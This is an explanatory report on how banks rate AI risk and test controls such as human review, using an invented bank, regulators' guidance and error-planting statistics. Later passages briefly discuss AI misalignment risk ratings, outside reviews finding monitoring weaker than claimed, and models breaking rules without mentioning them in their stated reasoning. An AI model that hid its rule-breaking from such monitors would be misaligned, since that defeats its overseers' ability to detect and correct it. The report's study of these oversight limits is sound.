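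Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Gorbett and colleagues cite research by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

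The correlation between models' results varies widely with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the models tested had strongly correlated results across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini was only 0.12. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74. A bank that chose this pair because of the 0.12 correlation could badly misjudge how the two would perform on its own letters.

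A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had apparently written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

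A bank can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their answers. It can't reveal an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so two models that misread a contract in the same way would pass.

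### Which controls on the bank's list count

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries use a method called layer of protection analysis to decide which safeguards to count. They take one accident scenario at a time and identify the safeguards that could each stop it. According to GE's *LOPA workflow*, a software manual, a safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it meets four requirements from the industrial safety standard IEC 61511:

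- Specificity: it acts on the event in the scenario.
- Independence: it still works when the original cause has occurred and the other layers have failed.
- Dependability: it works often enough to justify the reduction in risk that the engineers claim for it.
- Auditability: someone can inspect or test it.

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies similar tests to an alarm that warns when the liquid in a pressurized tank is low. If the liquid falls too far, pressure could escape and rupture equipment downstream. A controller normally closes a valve to prevent this. The alarm is independent because it has its own connections and hardware, so it still works if the controller fails. It is specific because it measures the liquid level, auditable because staff can inspect it, and dependable because it is available at least 90% of the time.

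The same tests apply to the invented bank's four controls. In this scenario, the assistant misstates a fee and the reply reaches the customer.

| Control | Specific | Independent | Dependable | Auditable | Separate layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | No, because the assistant can log in properly and still misstate the fee | Yes | Yes, against outsiders | Yes | No |
| Policy that staff must check every fee | Yes | No, because it works only through the reviewer | Only if staff follow it | Partly, by rechecking approved replies | No |
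| Reviewer | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer reads the contract and not an AI summary | At the measured catch rate | Yes, by planting known errors | Yes |
| Log | No, because it records the reply without stopping it | Yes | Yes, as a record | Yes | No |

Only the reviewer counts as a layer. The policy may be the reason the reviewer checks the fee, but the reviewer's measured catch rate already includes that effect, so counting the policy as a separate layer would count the effect twice.

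Suppose the bank had instead rated the login, the policy and the log at only 50% each and the reviewer at 60%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5%. The bank would expect 10 false statements to reach customers each month, at a cost of $5,000. In fact 80 would reach them, at a cost of $40,000, even though the bank had rated the reviewer accurately.

Whether a control counts as a separate layer depends on the scenario. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that a safeguard can qualify for one hazard and not another, and that mistakes in deciding which ones qualify are common. The login would count as a layer if an outsider were trying to use the assistant's account.

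Software that holds any reply whose fees don't match the customer's account record would be a real second layer. Suppose half of the 200 false statements are wrong fees and the software stops 90% of those. That leaves 110 false statements for the reviewer. If the reviewer still catches 60%, 44 reach customers, at a cost of $22,000. That is fewer than the 56 that would get past two highly dependent reviewers, and it brings the loss into the "low" band. But if the account record contains an outdated fee and the reviewer relies on that record instead of the signed contract, both checks will pass the same wrong figure.

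## What supervisors and industry say about relying on existing controls

Banks and their supervisors are debating whether AI needs its own risk framework, with separate committees, categories and rules, and whether existing controls reduce the losses that AI systems cause. In 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, and ASIFMA, the trade body for financial firms in Asia, both largely answered no to the first question. That doesn't settle the second, because a bank can keep its existing framework without knowing how many false statements its reviewers catch.

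### The industry's case for existing frameworks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. ASIFMA replied in January 2026 that it supported the aim and the principle of proportionality, under which requirements grow with risk. It mainly objected to duplication. MAS had proposed that firms with material AI risk set up a dedicated committee with members from several functions, but ASIFMA said most firms already have risk or cybersecurity committees that can do this work. It also wanted firms to rate AI with their existing methods for technology and outsourcing, arguing that a second assessment of the same system would add complexity without benefit.

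This is a good argument about committees. If the hypothetical bank's AI assistant leaked a customer's details, the leak would involve privacy, security and possibly a vendor. The bank already has people who handle each of these, and a new committee would probably have many of the same members.

ASIFMA also asked MAS to place minimal obligations on low-impact internal applications, such as IT helpdesk bots and contract review tools, and suggested that low-risk uses may not need the complete set of tests. It argued that firms now use AI in so many places that requiring a full register entry for each use could discourage them from adopting more.

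Contract review is a doubtful example of a low-risk use. In the COSO case described earlier, a legal team's internal tool extracted clauses less accurately after a vendor's update. If the invented bank used such a tool to fill in the fee records its reviewers consult, the tool's mistakes would reach customers even though customers never saw the tool. ASIFMA itself says that whether a tool is internal should inform its risk rating but not automatically determine it.

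The trade body does not claim that old methods suit every kind of AI. It told MAS that the draft still seemed to rely on assumptions from traditional machine learning and asked for more guidance on measuring and monitoring risk when several AI agents work together.

### Singapore's final guidelines

MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The law firm Hogan Lovells attributes the proposal to financial firms' wider and more complex use of AI and to increasing risks such as hallucination and security flaws. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had reviewed major banks' use of AI in 2024.

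Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft, says boards were to ensure that their firms' existing risk frameworks adequately covered AI. The draft also added requirements specific to AI, including an inventory of where a firm uses it.

Under the draft, firms would also rate each use of AI twice, once for inherent risk before controls and once for residual risk after them. The two ratings show how much a firm believes its controls reduce the risk. If the invented bank records only "low", nobody can tell whether the assistant is harmless or the bank is trusting its reviewers. If it records $100,000 before controls and $10,000 after them, its risk function can ask what justifies the $90,000 difference. The FCA's 2025 review suggests that some firms would struggle to answer.

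Several of the final terms resemble what the industry had requested. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) describes a phased start and a further consultation on AI agents. *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists application in proportion to risk as a key expectation. But MAS took a broader view of suppliers' AI than the industry wanted, according to *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026).

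| What ASIFMA asked for in January 2026 | What MAS did |
|---|---|
| Requirements that scale with risk | Told firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to risk |
| Checklists, toolkits and templates | Published a handbook with case studies in March 2026 |
| A longer or phased introduction | Set two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| A scope limited to AI that the firm itself procures | Held firms accountable for AI used in delivered services, including AI that third parties develop or operate |
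| More direction on systems with several agents | Planned a 2027 consultation on guidance for AI agents |

The order of the two stages could cause a problem. Requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle apply a year later. The draft put risk ratings in the first group and testing, human oversight and monitoring in the second. Under that grouping, a bank would have to rate its residual risk up to a year before MAS expected it to meet the standards for testing the controls that the rating depends on. A careful bank could measure its controls during that year, but others might base the ratings on judgment and find them hard to revise later.

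The disagreement about suppliers is partly over what a bank can know about their systems. ASIFMA argued that firms should not have to meet life cycle obligations for AI that runs entirely inside a supplier's environment. A bank can't inspect or configure such a system, and suppliers often change their products without telling customers.

But a bank can test what the supplier delivers. If a contractor uses AI to write the invented bank's letters to customers who have missed payments, the bank can compare a sample of the letters with the customers' contracts without knowing which model wrote them. Unannounced changes make this sampling more useful, since the bank may have no other way to notice that the letters have become worse. Most firms in the Bank of England survey relied mainly on suppliers' assurances instead.

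### The US position

US supervisors initially excluded generative AI from their guidance on model risk. The OCC issued *Model Risk Management* (2026) on April 17 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults, but not a generative AI assistant that writes to borrowers.

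There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months may soon be out of date, as ASIFMA also warned MAS. The exclusion also fits Hsu's view that generative AI differs too much from a conventional model for the old process to suit it.

But it leaves banks with less guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers must sort out many of their concerns about agentic AI themselves. A bank that lists "model validation" among the controls on its assistant can't use this guidance to show that the validation was adequate. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC says it will not criticize a bank for failing to comply.

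On November 4, the OCC addressed part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Like NIST, the agency now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. In its view, AI introduces, amplifies or modifies risks that banks already recognize, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. It says a bank should identify, measure, monitor and control AI's contribution to those risks within its own risk management framework.

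The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, appear under more than one pillar. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the invented bank.

| Pillar | Components | A question for the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the assistant write to customers who have missed payments? |
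| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does a false statement cost if it reaches a customer? |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Can reviewers see the customer's contract? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Who would notice if the error rate rose? |
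| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Could employees write the replies if the bank switched the assistant off? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | What share of false statements do reviewers catch? |

Almost every component is a control area that banks had before they used generative AI. The OCC describes how AI may affect each one, so it can list sixteen sets of AI-specific considerations and still say that AI is not a separate category.

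The assurance pillar matters most for a discount. The OCC defines it as evidence that controls on the AI system "continue to operate effectively". An old test of how well reviewers checked employees' letters would not qualify, because it didn't test a control on the AI system. A test done before the vendor's last update might not qualify either.

However, the framework puts little direct pressure on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that examiners are to tailor their work to how material each use of AI is. An examiner can ask the invented bank what share of false statements its reviewers catch, but the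 framework doesn't require the bank to have an answer.

The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it. Like the invented bank's approval log, that statement doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed.

The ECB can already compare banks' ratings of their own IT controls with facts such as overdue audit findings. A supervisor could do the same for AI by asking a bank to rate its human review and to report how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

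### One framework, two possible ratings

Suppose the invented bank fully accepts the OCC's position. It records false statements under operational and compliance risk, has its existing committee oversee the assistant, and keeps the same register and formula. The inherent risk is $100,000 a month. The bank still has to enter a figure for how effective its review is, and choosing a framework does not provide that figure.

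Another bank with an identical assistant might instead create an AI committee, an AI risk category and an AI policy, but its calculation would still be missing the same figure. The results below assume that the review catches 60% of false statements.

| | Copies the 90% rating from its old letter review | Measures the review and finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing framework | Expects to lose $10,000 and loses $40,000 | Expects to lose $40,000 and does |
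| New AI framework | Expects to lose $10,000 and loses $40,000 | Expects to lose $40,000 and does |

The accuracy of the estimate depends entirely on the measurement, not on the choice of framework. An existing committee can insist on the measurement, though a new one might be more likely to.

A bank that says its existing framework is good enough for AI should also apply that framework's tests and standards of evidence to the AI system. Under the US auditing standard described earlier, asking people about a control is never enough by itself to conclude that it works.

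When a bank adopts a new AI tool, it needs expensive new tests only for controls such as human review, whose results depend on the kind of errors the worker makes. For a control such as a payment limit, the bank only has to confirm that the limit applies to the assistant's payments. This answers an objection a bank might raise, that it has already tested these controls and can't afford to test all of them again for every new tool.

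New evidence can also support the industry's position. ASIFMA told MAS that kill switches may not be feasible for some systems, and asked when other measures, such as limiting a system's output or rerouting its work, would be enough. If a test shows that the invented bank can reroute all incoming letters to employees within an hour, rerouting could limit losses about as well as a switch that takes an hour to use, and the bank should then give both the same credit for reducing risk.

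### Risks that add up across systems

The best reason for some AI-specific controls is that existing risk categories can separate related risks. A wrong fee may go into the risk register as a compliance risk, an attack through a customer's letter as a cybersecurity risk, and a bad update as a vendor risk. Each has a different owner, so everyone may miss that all three involve the same model.

Suppose the invented bank has five assistants built on the same vendor's model, each with a residual loss of $20,000 a month. Each is below the $25,000 limit for a "low" rating, but together they cost the bank $100,000 a month. If an update to the model raises every assistant's error rate by half and the controls catch the same share of errors as before, each assistant's loss rises to $30,000 and all five exceed the limit in the same month.

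Supervisors differ on whether banks should assess their AI risk in total. The OCC says its framework may help link AI risk to a bank's wider risk management, but does not imply that banks must add up their AI risk. The Singapore draft, as Baker McKenzie summarizes it, had firms periodically review their aggregate risk across all uses of AI. The Singapore approach suits the five assistants better and doesn't require a separate framework. The bank needs a list of its AI systems that shows which model each one uses and how large its estimated loss is. ASIFMA objected to recording full details of every use but accepted a minimal entry for lower-risk ones, which could hold those two facts.

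### Proportionate to which risk?

MAS, the OCC and ASIFMA all favor proportionality, but they disagree about what should make a system high-risk. The Singapore draft named at least three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Most of ASIFMA's members opposed using complexity as a main dimension, because a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complex internal tool may do little harm. They also pointed out that if every AI agent counts as complex, firms can't use complexity to tell agents apart.

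The OCC agrees. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with internal drafts.

Complexity still deserves some weight, and ASIFMA would allow it as a secondary factor. It affects how well the bank can predict wrong fees, though not how much a wrong fee costs the bank. An engineer can read the rules inside a fee calculator, but the bank has to estimate a language model's error rate by sampling the letters it writes.

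A more troublesome item on the OCC's list says a bank may classify a system partly by the degree of human oversight, which is also a control. The criterion makes some sense, since an assistant that needs approval for every letter can do less on its own than one that sends letters directly. But if the invented bank puts its assistant in a lower tier because employees review the drafts, and then applies a 90% discount for the same review, it counts the review twice. Banks made a similar mistake in the ECB's questionnaire when they confused inherent and residual risk.

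Proportionality can also become circular when an untested estimate of a control's effectiveness determines whether the control is tested. Suppose the invented bank uses residual risk to decide how thoroughly to test its controls. It believes its review is 90% effective, so it estimates a loss of $10,000, rates the assistant "low" and skips the test that would have shown the review to be 60% effective.

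Basing the amount of testing on inherent risk avoids this. The assistant's inherent risk is $100,000 a month, which easily justifies a 40-hour, $2,000 test of the review. The assistant is low-risk only if its reviewers catch at least 75% of the false statements. The bank's helpdesk bot might waste $500 of staff time a month with no controls at all, so it is low-risk even if every control fails. The same test would cost as much as four months of the bot's errors, so the bank can reasonably skip it, as ASIFMA would like.

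## What evidence justifies a lower risk rating

The invented bank can lower its assistant's rating on the strength of its human review if four conditions hold:

- The review acts on the failure in question, which here is a false statement in a reply.
- The bank has tested the review on this assistant's drafts, at the volume its reviewers really handle.
- The review fails independently of any other control that the bank also counts.
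- The bank repeats the test after any change that could alter the result.

Testing and retesting take the most work, and auditors have had rules for both since long before generative AI.

### What auditors do without a test

An auditor who relies on a company's controls can check fewer of its transactions. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, which covers how auditors respond to the risk of errors in a company's accounts, requires evidence that those controls were well designed and worked during the entire period of reliance. Without enough evidence, the auditor must set control risk, the risk that the controls will miss a material error, at its maximum.

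Under this rule, the invented bank would keep the assistant's residual risk at the full $100,000 a month until somebody tested the review. The unit that claimed the 90% rating would have to produce evidence for it, and the bank could reject the rating without proving that the review was useless.

The PCAOB also tells auditors to test a control itself, rather than infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. A bank makes this inference when it points to a lack of complaints about its assistant. Auditors also need more persuasive evidence the more they rely on a control, so a bank should need a better test to claim 90% than 30%.

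Evidence should cover the whole period because a control can stop working without anyone noticing. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the AI company revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous content. A favorable test from before the gap would not have covered those eleven months.

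### From a control on paper to one that counts

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It gives credit for a control only when there is evidence that the control works. Srivastava, an independent researcher who published the method in November 2026, acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. The method is useful as a precise set of rules, but there is no evidence yet that organizations using it have fewer losses.

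In R-BED, controls can lower a system's residual risk but never its inherent classification. A system that could cause severe or irreversible harm stays in the high-consequence class however good its controls are, and the class determines how much evidence the organization needs.

Srivastava grades the evidence for a control on four levels. The last column applies them to the invented bank.

| Level | What the organization has established | The invented bank's review |
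|---|---|---|
| Present | The control exists and is on record | The manual requires an employee to approve every reply |
| Designed | Someone has reviewed the design and found no way for the model to bypass it | Reviewers see the contract, and software holds every reply until they approve it |
| Observed | Measured effectiveness meets a threshold set in advance | Reviewers catch enough known errors in a test |
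| Verified | An independent party has checked the measurement | Internal audit has checked the test and its result |

For high-consequence harms, a control must reach at least "observed" to count, and Srivastava expects "verified". A control that misses its threshold stays at "designed". Having a person in the process does not by itself justify a lower rating. The organization must measure how many known errors the reviewers detect at a realistic workload, and the reviewers must have the power to block or reverse the system's actions.

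Setting the threshold in advance prevents a bank from measuring a 60% catch rate and then deciding that 60% is enough. The invented bank's threshold is 75%, the catch rate it needs to keep its monthly loss within the $25,000 limit for a "low" rating.

Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. A check on the company's server is supposed to reject any refund above a limit. Before testing, the company decides it must be confident that no more than 10% of over-limit attempts would succeed. Testers force 25 such attempts and none succeeds, but the check doesn't pass, because a true success rate as high as 13.7% is compatible with that result. The company then adds an independent authorization service, and a separate team forces 60 attempts. Again none succeeds, and the upper limit on the success rate is now 6.0%, which meets the company's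 requirement.

Even then, the company may run only a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. It has no evidence from realistic operation that unauthorized refunds never go through, and the pilot's success depends on the server checks working.

### Planting errors and counting the misses

The most direct way to measure how well human reviewers catch errors is to plant drafts with known errors in their ordinary queue and count how many they catch. Software must remove any planted draft that a reviewer approves, so it doesn't reach a customer.

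The bank could instead wait for the assistant's own errors, but they are rare. To find 100 of them at a rate of 2%, someone would have to compare about 5,000 drafts with customers' contracts, which would take 167 hours at two minutes each. A test with 100 planted errors might take 40 hours, with 35 to prepare the drafts and five for the reviewers to read them. At $50 an hour, the test would cost $2,000.

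If the reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different result. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Here the interval runs from roughly 50% to 69%. If the bank assumes a catch rate of 50%, the low end of the interval, the residual risk is $50,000 a month, five times the $10,000 it first claimed.

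Planting more errors narrows the interval. In each row of the table, the reviewers catch 60%.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Residual loss at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% | $59,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | $50,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | $45,000 |
| 1,600 | 960 | 58% to 62% | $42,000 |

The best estimate of the loss, $40,000, is the right figure for setting aside money for refunds, because the bank will probably need about that much. A risk rating also determines how much freedom the assistant gets, and a bank that overrates its review may expand the assistant before discovering the mistake. Using the low end overstates the loss but makes that mistake less likely. It also gives the business unit a reason to pay for a larger test, since a larger test will usually raise the figure the unit can claim for the review.

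A cautious method can also give a good control too high a risk rating. To show with this method that the review catches at least 75% of errors, the reviewers would need to catch at least 84 of 100 planted errors. A review that truly catches 80% would reach that number only about one time in five. To give such a review an 80% chance of passing, the bank would need about 560 planted errors, which would cost roughly $11,200 at the same cost per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the bank gains from a "low" rating.

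Reviewers can catch every error in a small test and still have a significant miss rate. If they miss 10% of errors, the chance that they catch 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, so 29 straight catches rule out a miss rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. According to Srivastava, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and 0.1% takes 2,995. After n tests with no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. (The limits in the refund example are slightly higher than 3/n because they come from a stricter calculation.) If the invented bank's reviewers caught all 30 errors in a small test, that would only just support the 90% rating the bank had claimed without any test.

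For a control that the bank can switch off, such as software that compares fees with account records, Srivastava suggests running the same test with and without it. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with the control off and 1 of 80 with it on. The harm rate falls from 30% to 1.25%, so the control appears to remove about 96% of the harm. But both rates are uncertain, and if the true rate is at the high end of its range with the control and at the low end without it, the control removes only about 59%.

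### How planted errors can mislead

The interval accounts for chance but not for a badly designed test. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because employees who invent errors tend to think of mistakes they have seen before. Suppose half of the 100 planted errors are obvious, such as a fee with an extra zero, and half are plausible. Reviewers catch 45 of the obvious ones and 15 of the plausible ones, which gives the same 60%. If four fifths of the assistant's real errors are plausible, the review catches only 42% of them, and the monthly loss is $58,000. The bank can reduce this problem by planting false statements that the assistant produced in earlier samples.

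How common errors are in the queue can also distort the result, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the bank plants all 100 in one week, the share of drafts with a false statement rises from 2% to almost 6%, and the reviewers may catch a larger share of errors than usual. Spreading the errors over four months keeps the share of drafts with a false statement at about 2.2% but delays the result.

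Reviewers who know about a test may also read more carefully during it. A manager who wants a good result could warn them or choose easy errors. Srivastava concedes that such tests are costly and open to gaming, and gives no credit on high-consequence matters to a team that measured only its own oversight. The PCAOB requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, for example by varying the timing or arriving unannounced. A bank could have its risk function write the errors and choose the dates without telling the unit.

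Even if a test is run honestly, its results apply only to the people who took it. Suppose one of the bank's three reviewers catches 90% of errors and the other two catch 45% each, for an average of 60%. If the best reviewer leaves and the replacement also catches 45%, the team's rate falls to 45%, which is below the interval from the test. The bank should therefore record results for each reviewer, and also count the correct drafts to which reviewers add errors.

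Process-safety engineers commonly cap how much risk reduction they credit to a person's response to an alarm. A bank could do the same by assuming that no human review catches more than 90% of errors, whatever the test result. If its reviewers caught all 300 planted errors in a test, the statistics would support a catch rate of about 99% and a residual loss of $1,000 a month. With the cap, the bank would record $10,000 a month, to allow for ways the test was easier than the job.

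### When a test result expires

The invented bank doesn't need to repeat every test after every change. In Srivastava's approach, organizations list what each test result depends on, such as the model, the instructions or a payment system, and how strongly it depends on each. A major change to something critical invalidates the result, and a minor one requires a new test. Results that don't depend on the changed part remain valid.

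| Change at the invented bank | Assistant's 2% error rate | Reviewers' catch rate | $5,000 cap on daily refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Retest | Retest, because the errors may look different | Still valid |
| Output doubles with the same staff | Still valid if the mix of letters is the same | Retest | Still valid |
| Two of the three reviewers leave | Still valid | Retest | Still valid |
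| The assistant gets access to a second payment system | Still valid | Still valid for letters | Retest |

Auditors consider similar changes when they decide how much to rely on last year's tests. The PCAOB's factors include changes in the volume or nature of transactions and in key personnel. The PCAOB also considers an automated control generally less risky than one that depends on an individual, if the company's general IT controls work. The refund cap in the table needs retesting least often for much the same reason.

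This scheme can miss the combined effect of small changes. Twenty edits to the assistant's instructions might each be too minor to require a test but together change how it describes fees. Srivastava doesn't model this accumulation but suggests that organizations set a limit on it. The invented bank could repeat its tests after every ten edits or three months, whichever comes first.

Some controls also depend on features of today's models that developers may not preserve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns of this for techniques used to oversee AI agents. For example, a bank might detect rule-breaking by reading a model's stated reasons, which works only while the model mentions the rule it is breaking. If a new model usually doesn't mention the rule, the bank will log fewer violations even though the model breaks the rule just as often.

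### Low risk that owes little to controls

A system can deserve a low risk rating even if nobody has shown that its controls work, because it may be unable to do much harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues for a low rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It does so partly because it considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and partly because it expects its monitoring and other measures to prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

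Three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, checked this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

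The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They accepted Anthropic's rating but rejected much of the reasoning behind it. As outside reviewers, they had little obvious motive to do so, which makes their criticism more credible.

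In the terms used for the bank, Anthropic's inherent risk was low and the size of its discount was unknown. The rating is the same as it would be with strong controls, but it lasts only as long as the models' capabilities stay limited. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company had already raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous also becomes harder to obtain as models improve. The same report says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

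A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A system can therefore have a low risk rating while being close to needing a higher one.

A bank can similarly credit a control for low risk that comes from the AI's limited ability. Suppose the invented bank's assistant has access to the payment system but nearly always fails to complete a transfer, so wrong transfers cost only $500 a month. The bank credits its payment monitoring, which it has never tested, and rates it 90% effective. Then the vendor supplies a better model that completes transfers easily, and the inherent risk rises to $50,000 a month. Based on its 90% rating, the bank expects to lose $5,000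 a month, but if the monitoring catches only 30% of wrong transfers, it will lose $35,000.

The bank would have avoided this by writing "the model rarely completes a transfer" in the register as the reason for its low rating. Anyone installing the new model could then see that the reason no longer applied. The best time to test the monitoring is before the upgrade, using planted transfers, because the assistant makes too few real ones for the bank to learn much from.

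### When testing costs more than the harm

A bank needs to test a control only if it wants that control to count toward a lower risk rating. Auditors have the same choice, since the PCAOB lets them decline to rely on a control and check the accounts more thoroughly instead. The choice matters because a bank with dozens of AI tools may reasonably object that it can't afford to test every control on every tool. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody knows how much work it would take to keep R-BED's records at scale.

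Suppose the invented bank uses an AI tool to sort 10,000 letters a month, and it sends 1% of them to the wrong department. Someone forwards each misdirected letter the next day, at a cost of $5 in staff time and delay. The inherent risk is $500 a month, too little to justify a $2,000 test of how well employees spot misdirected letters. The bank should record and accept that risk without claiming a discount for the letters employees notice and forward.

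The bank could instead claim, without a test, that employees catch 90% of the errors and record a residual risk of $50. The tool would be rated "low" with or without this claim, but the claim would matter if the bank started using the tool for reports of fraud, where a day's delay costs an average of $500. The same 100 errors would then cost $50,000 a month. If the bank still assumed that employees caught 90% of them, it would record $5,000 and keep the "low" rating. If it recorded the full $50,000, it would see that it needed to test its controls or change how it used the tool.

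Accepting the inherent risk is appropriate only when the harm is both small and reversible. A monthly average can obscure a rare but severe loss. For example, a data leak that happened once in ten years and cost $2 million would average about $16,700 a month, which is within the bank's "low" band. Srivastava treats any irreversible harm as high-consequence and requires organizations to examine a severe but plausible case as well as the average. The bank should test the access controls that prevent such a leak, even if the monthly average is low.

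If the harm is large and its controls aren't ready to be tested, the bank can reduce the inherent risk by using the system less. Letting the assistant draft 1,000 replies a month instead of 10,000 would cut the expected number of false statements from 200 to 20 and the inherent risk from $100,000 to $10,000. The assistant would then qualify for a "low" rating even if its reviewers caught nothing, and the bank could test the reviewers by planting errors in the smaller queue before deciding whether to expand it.
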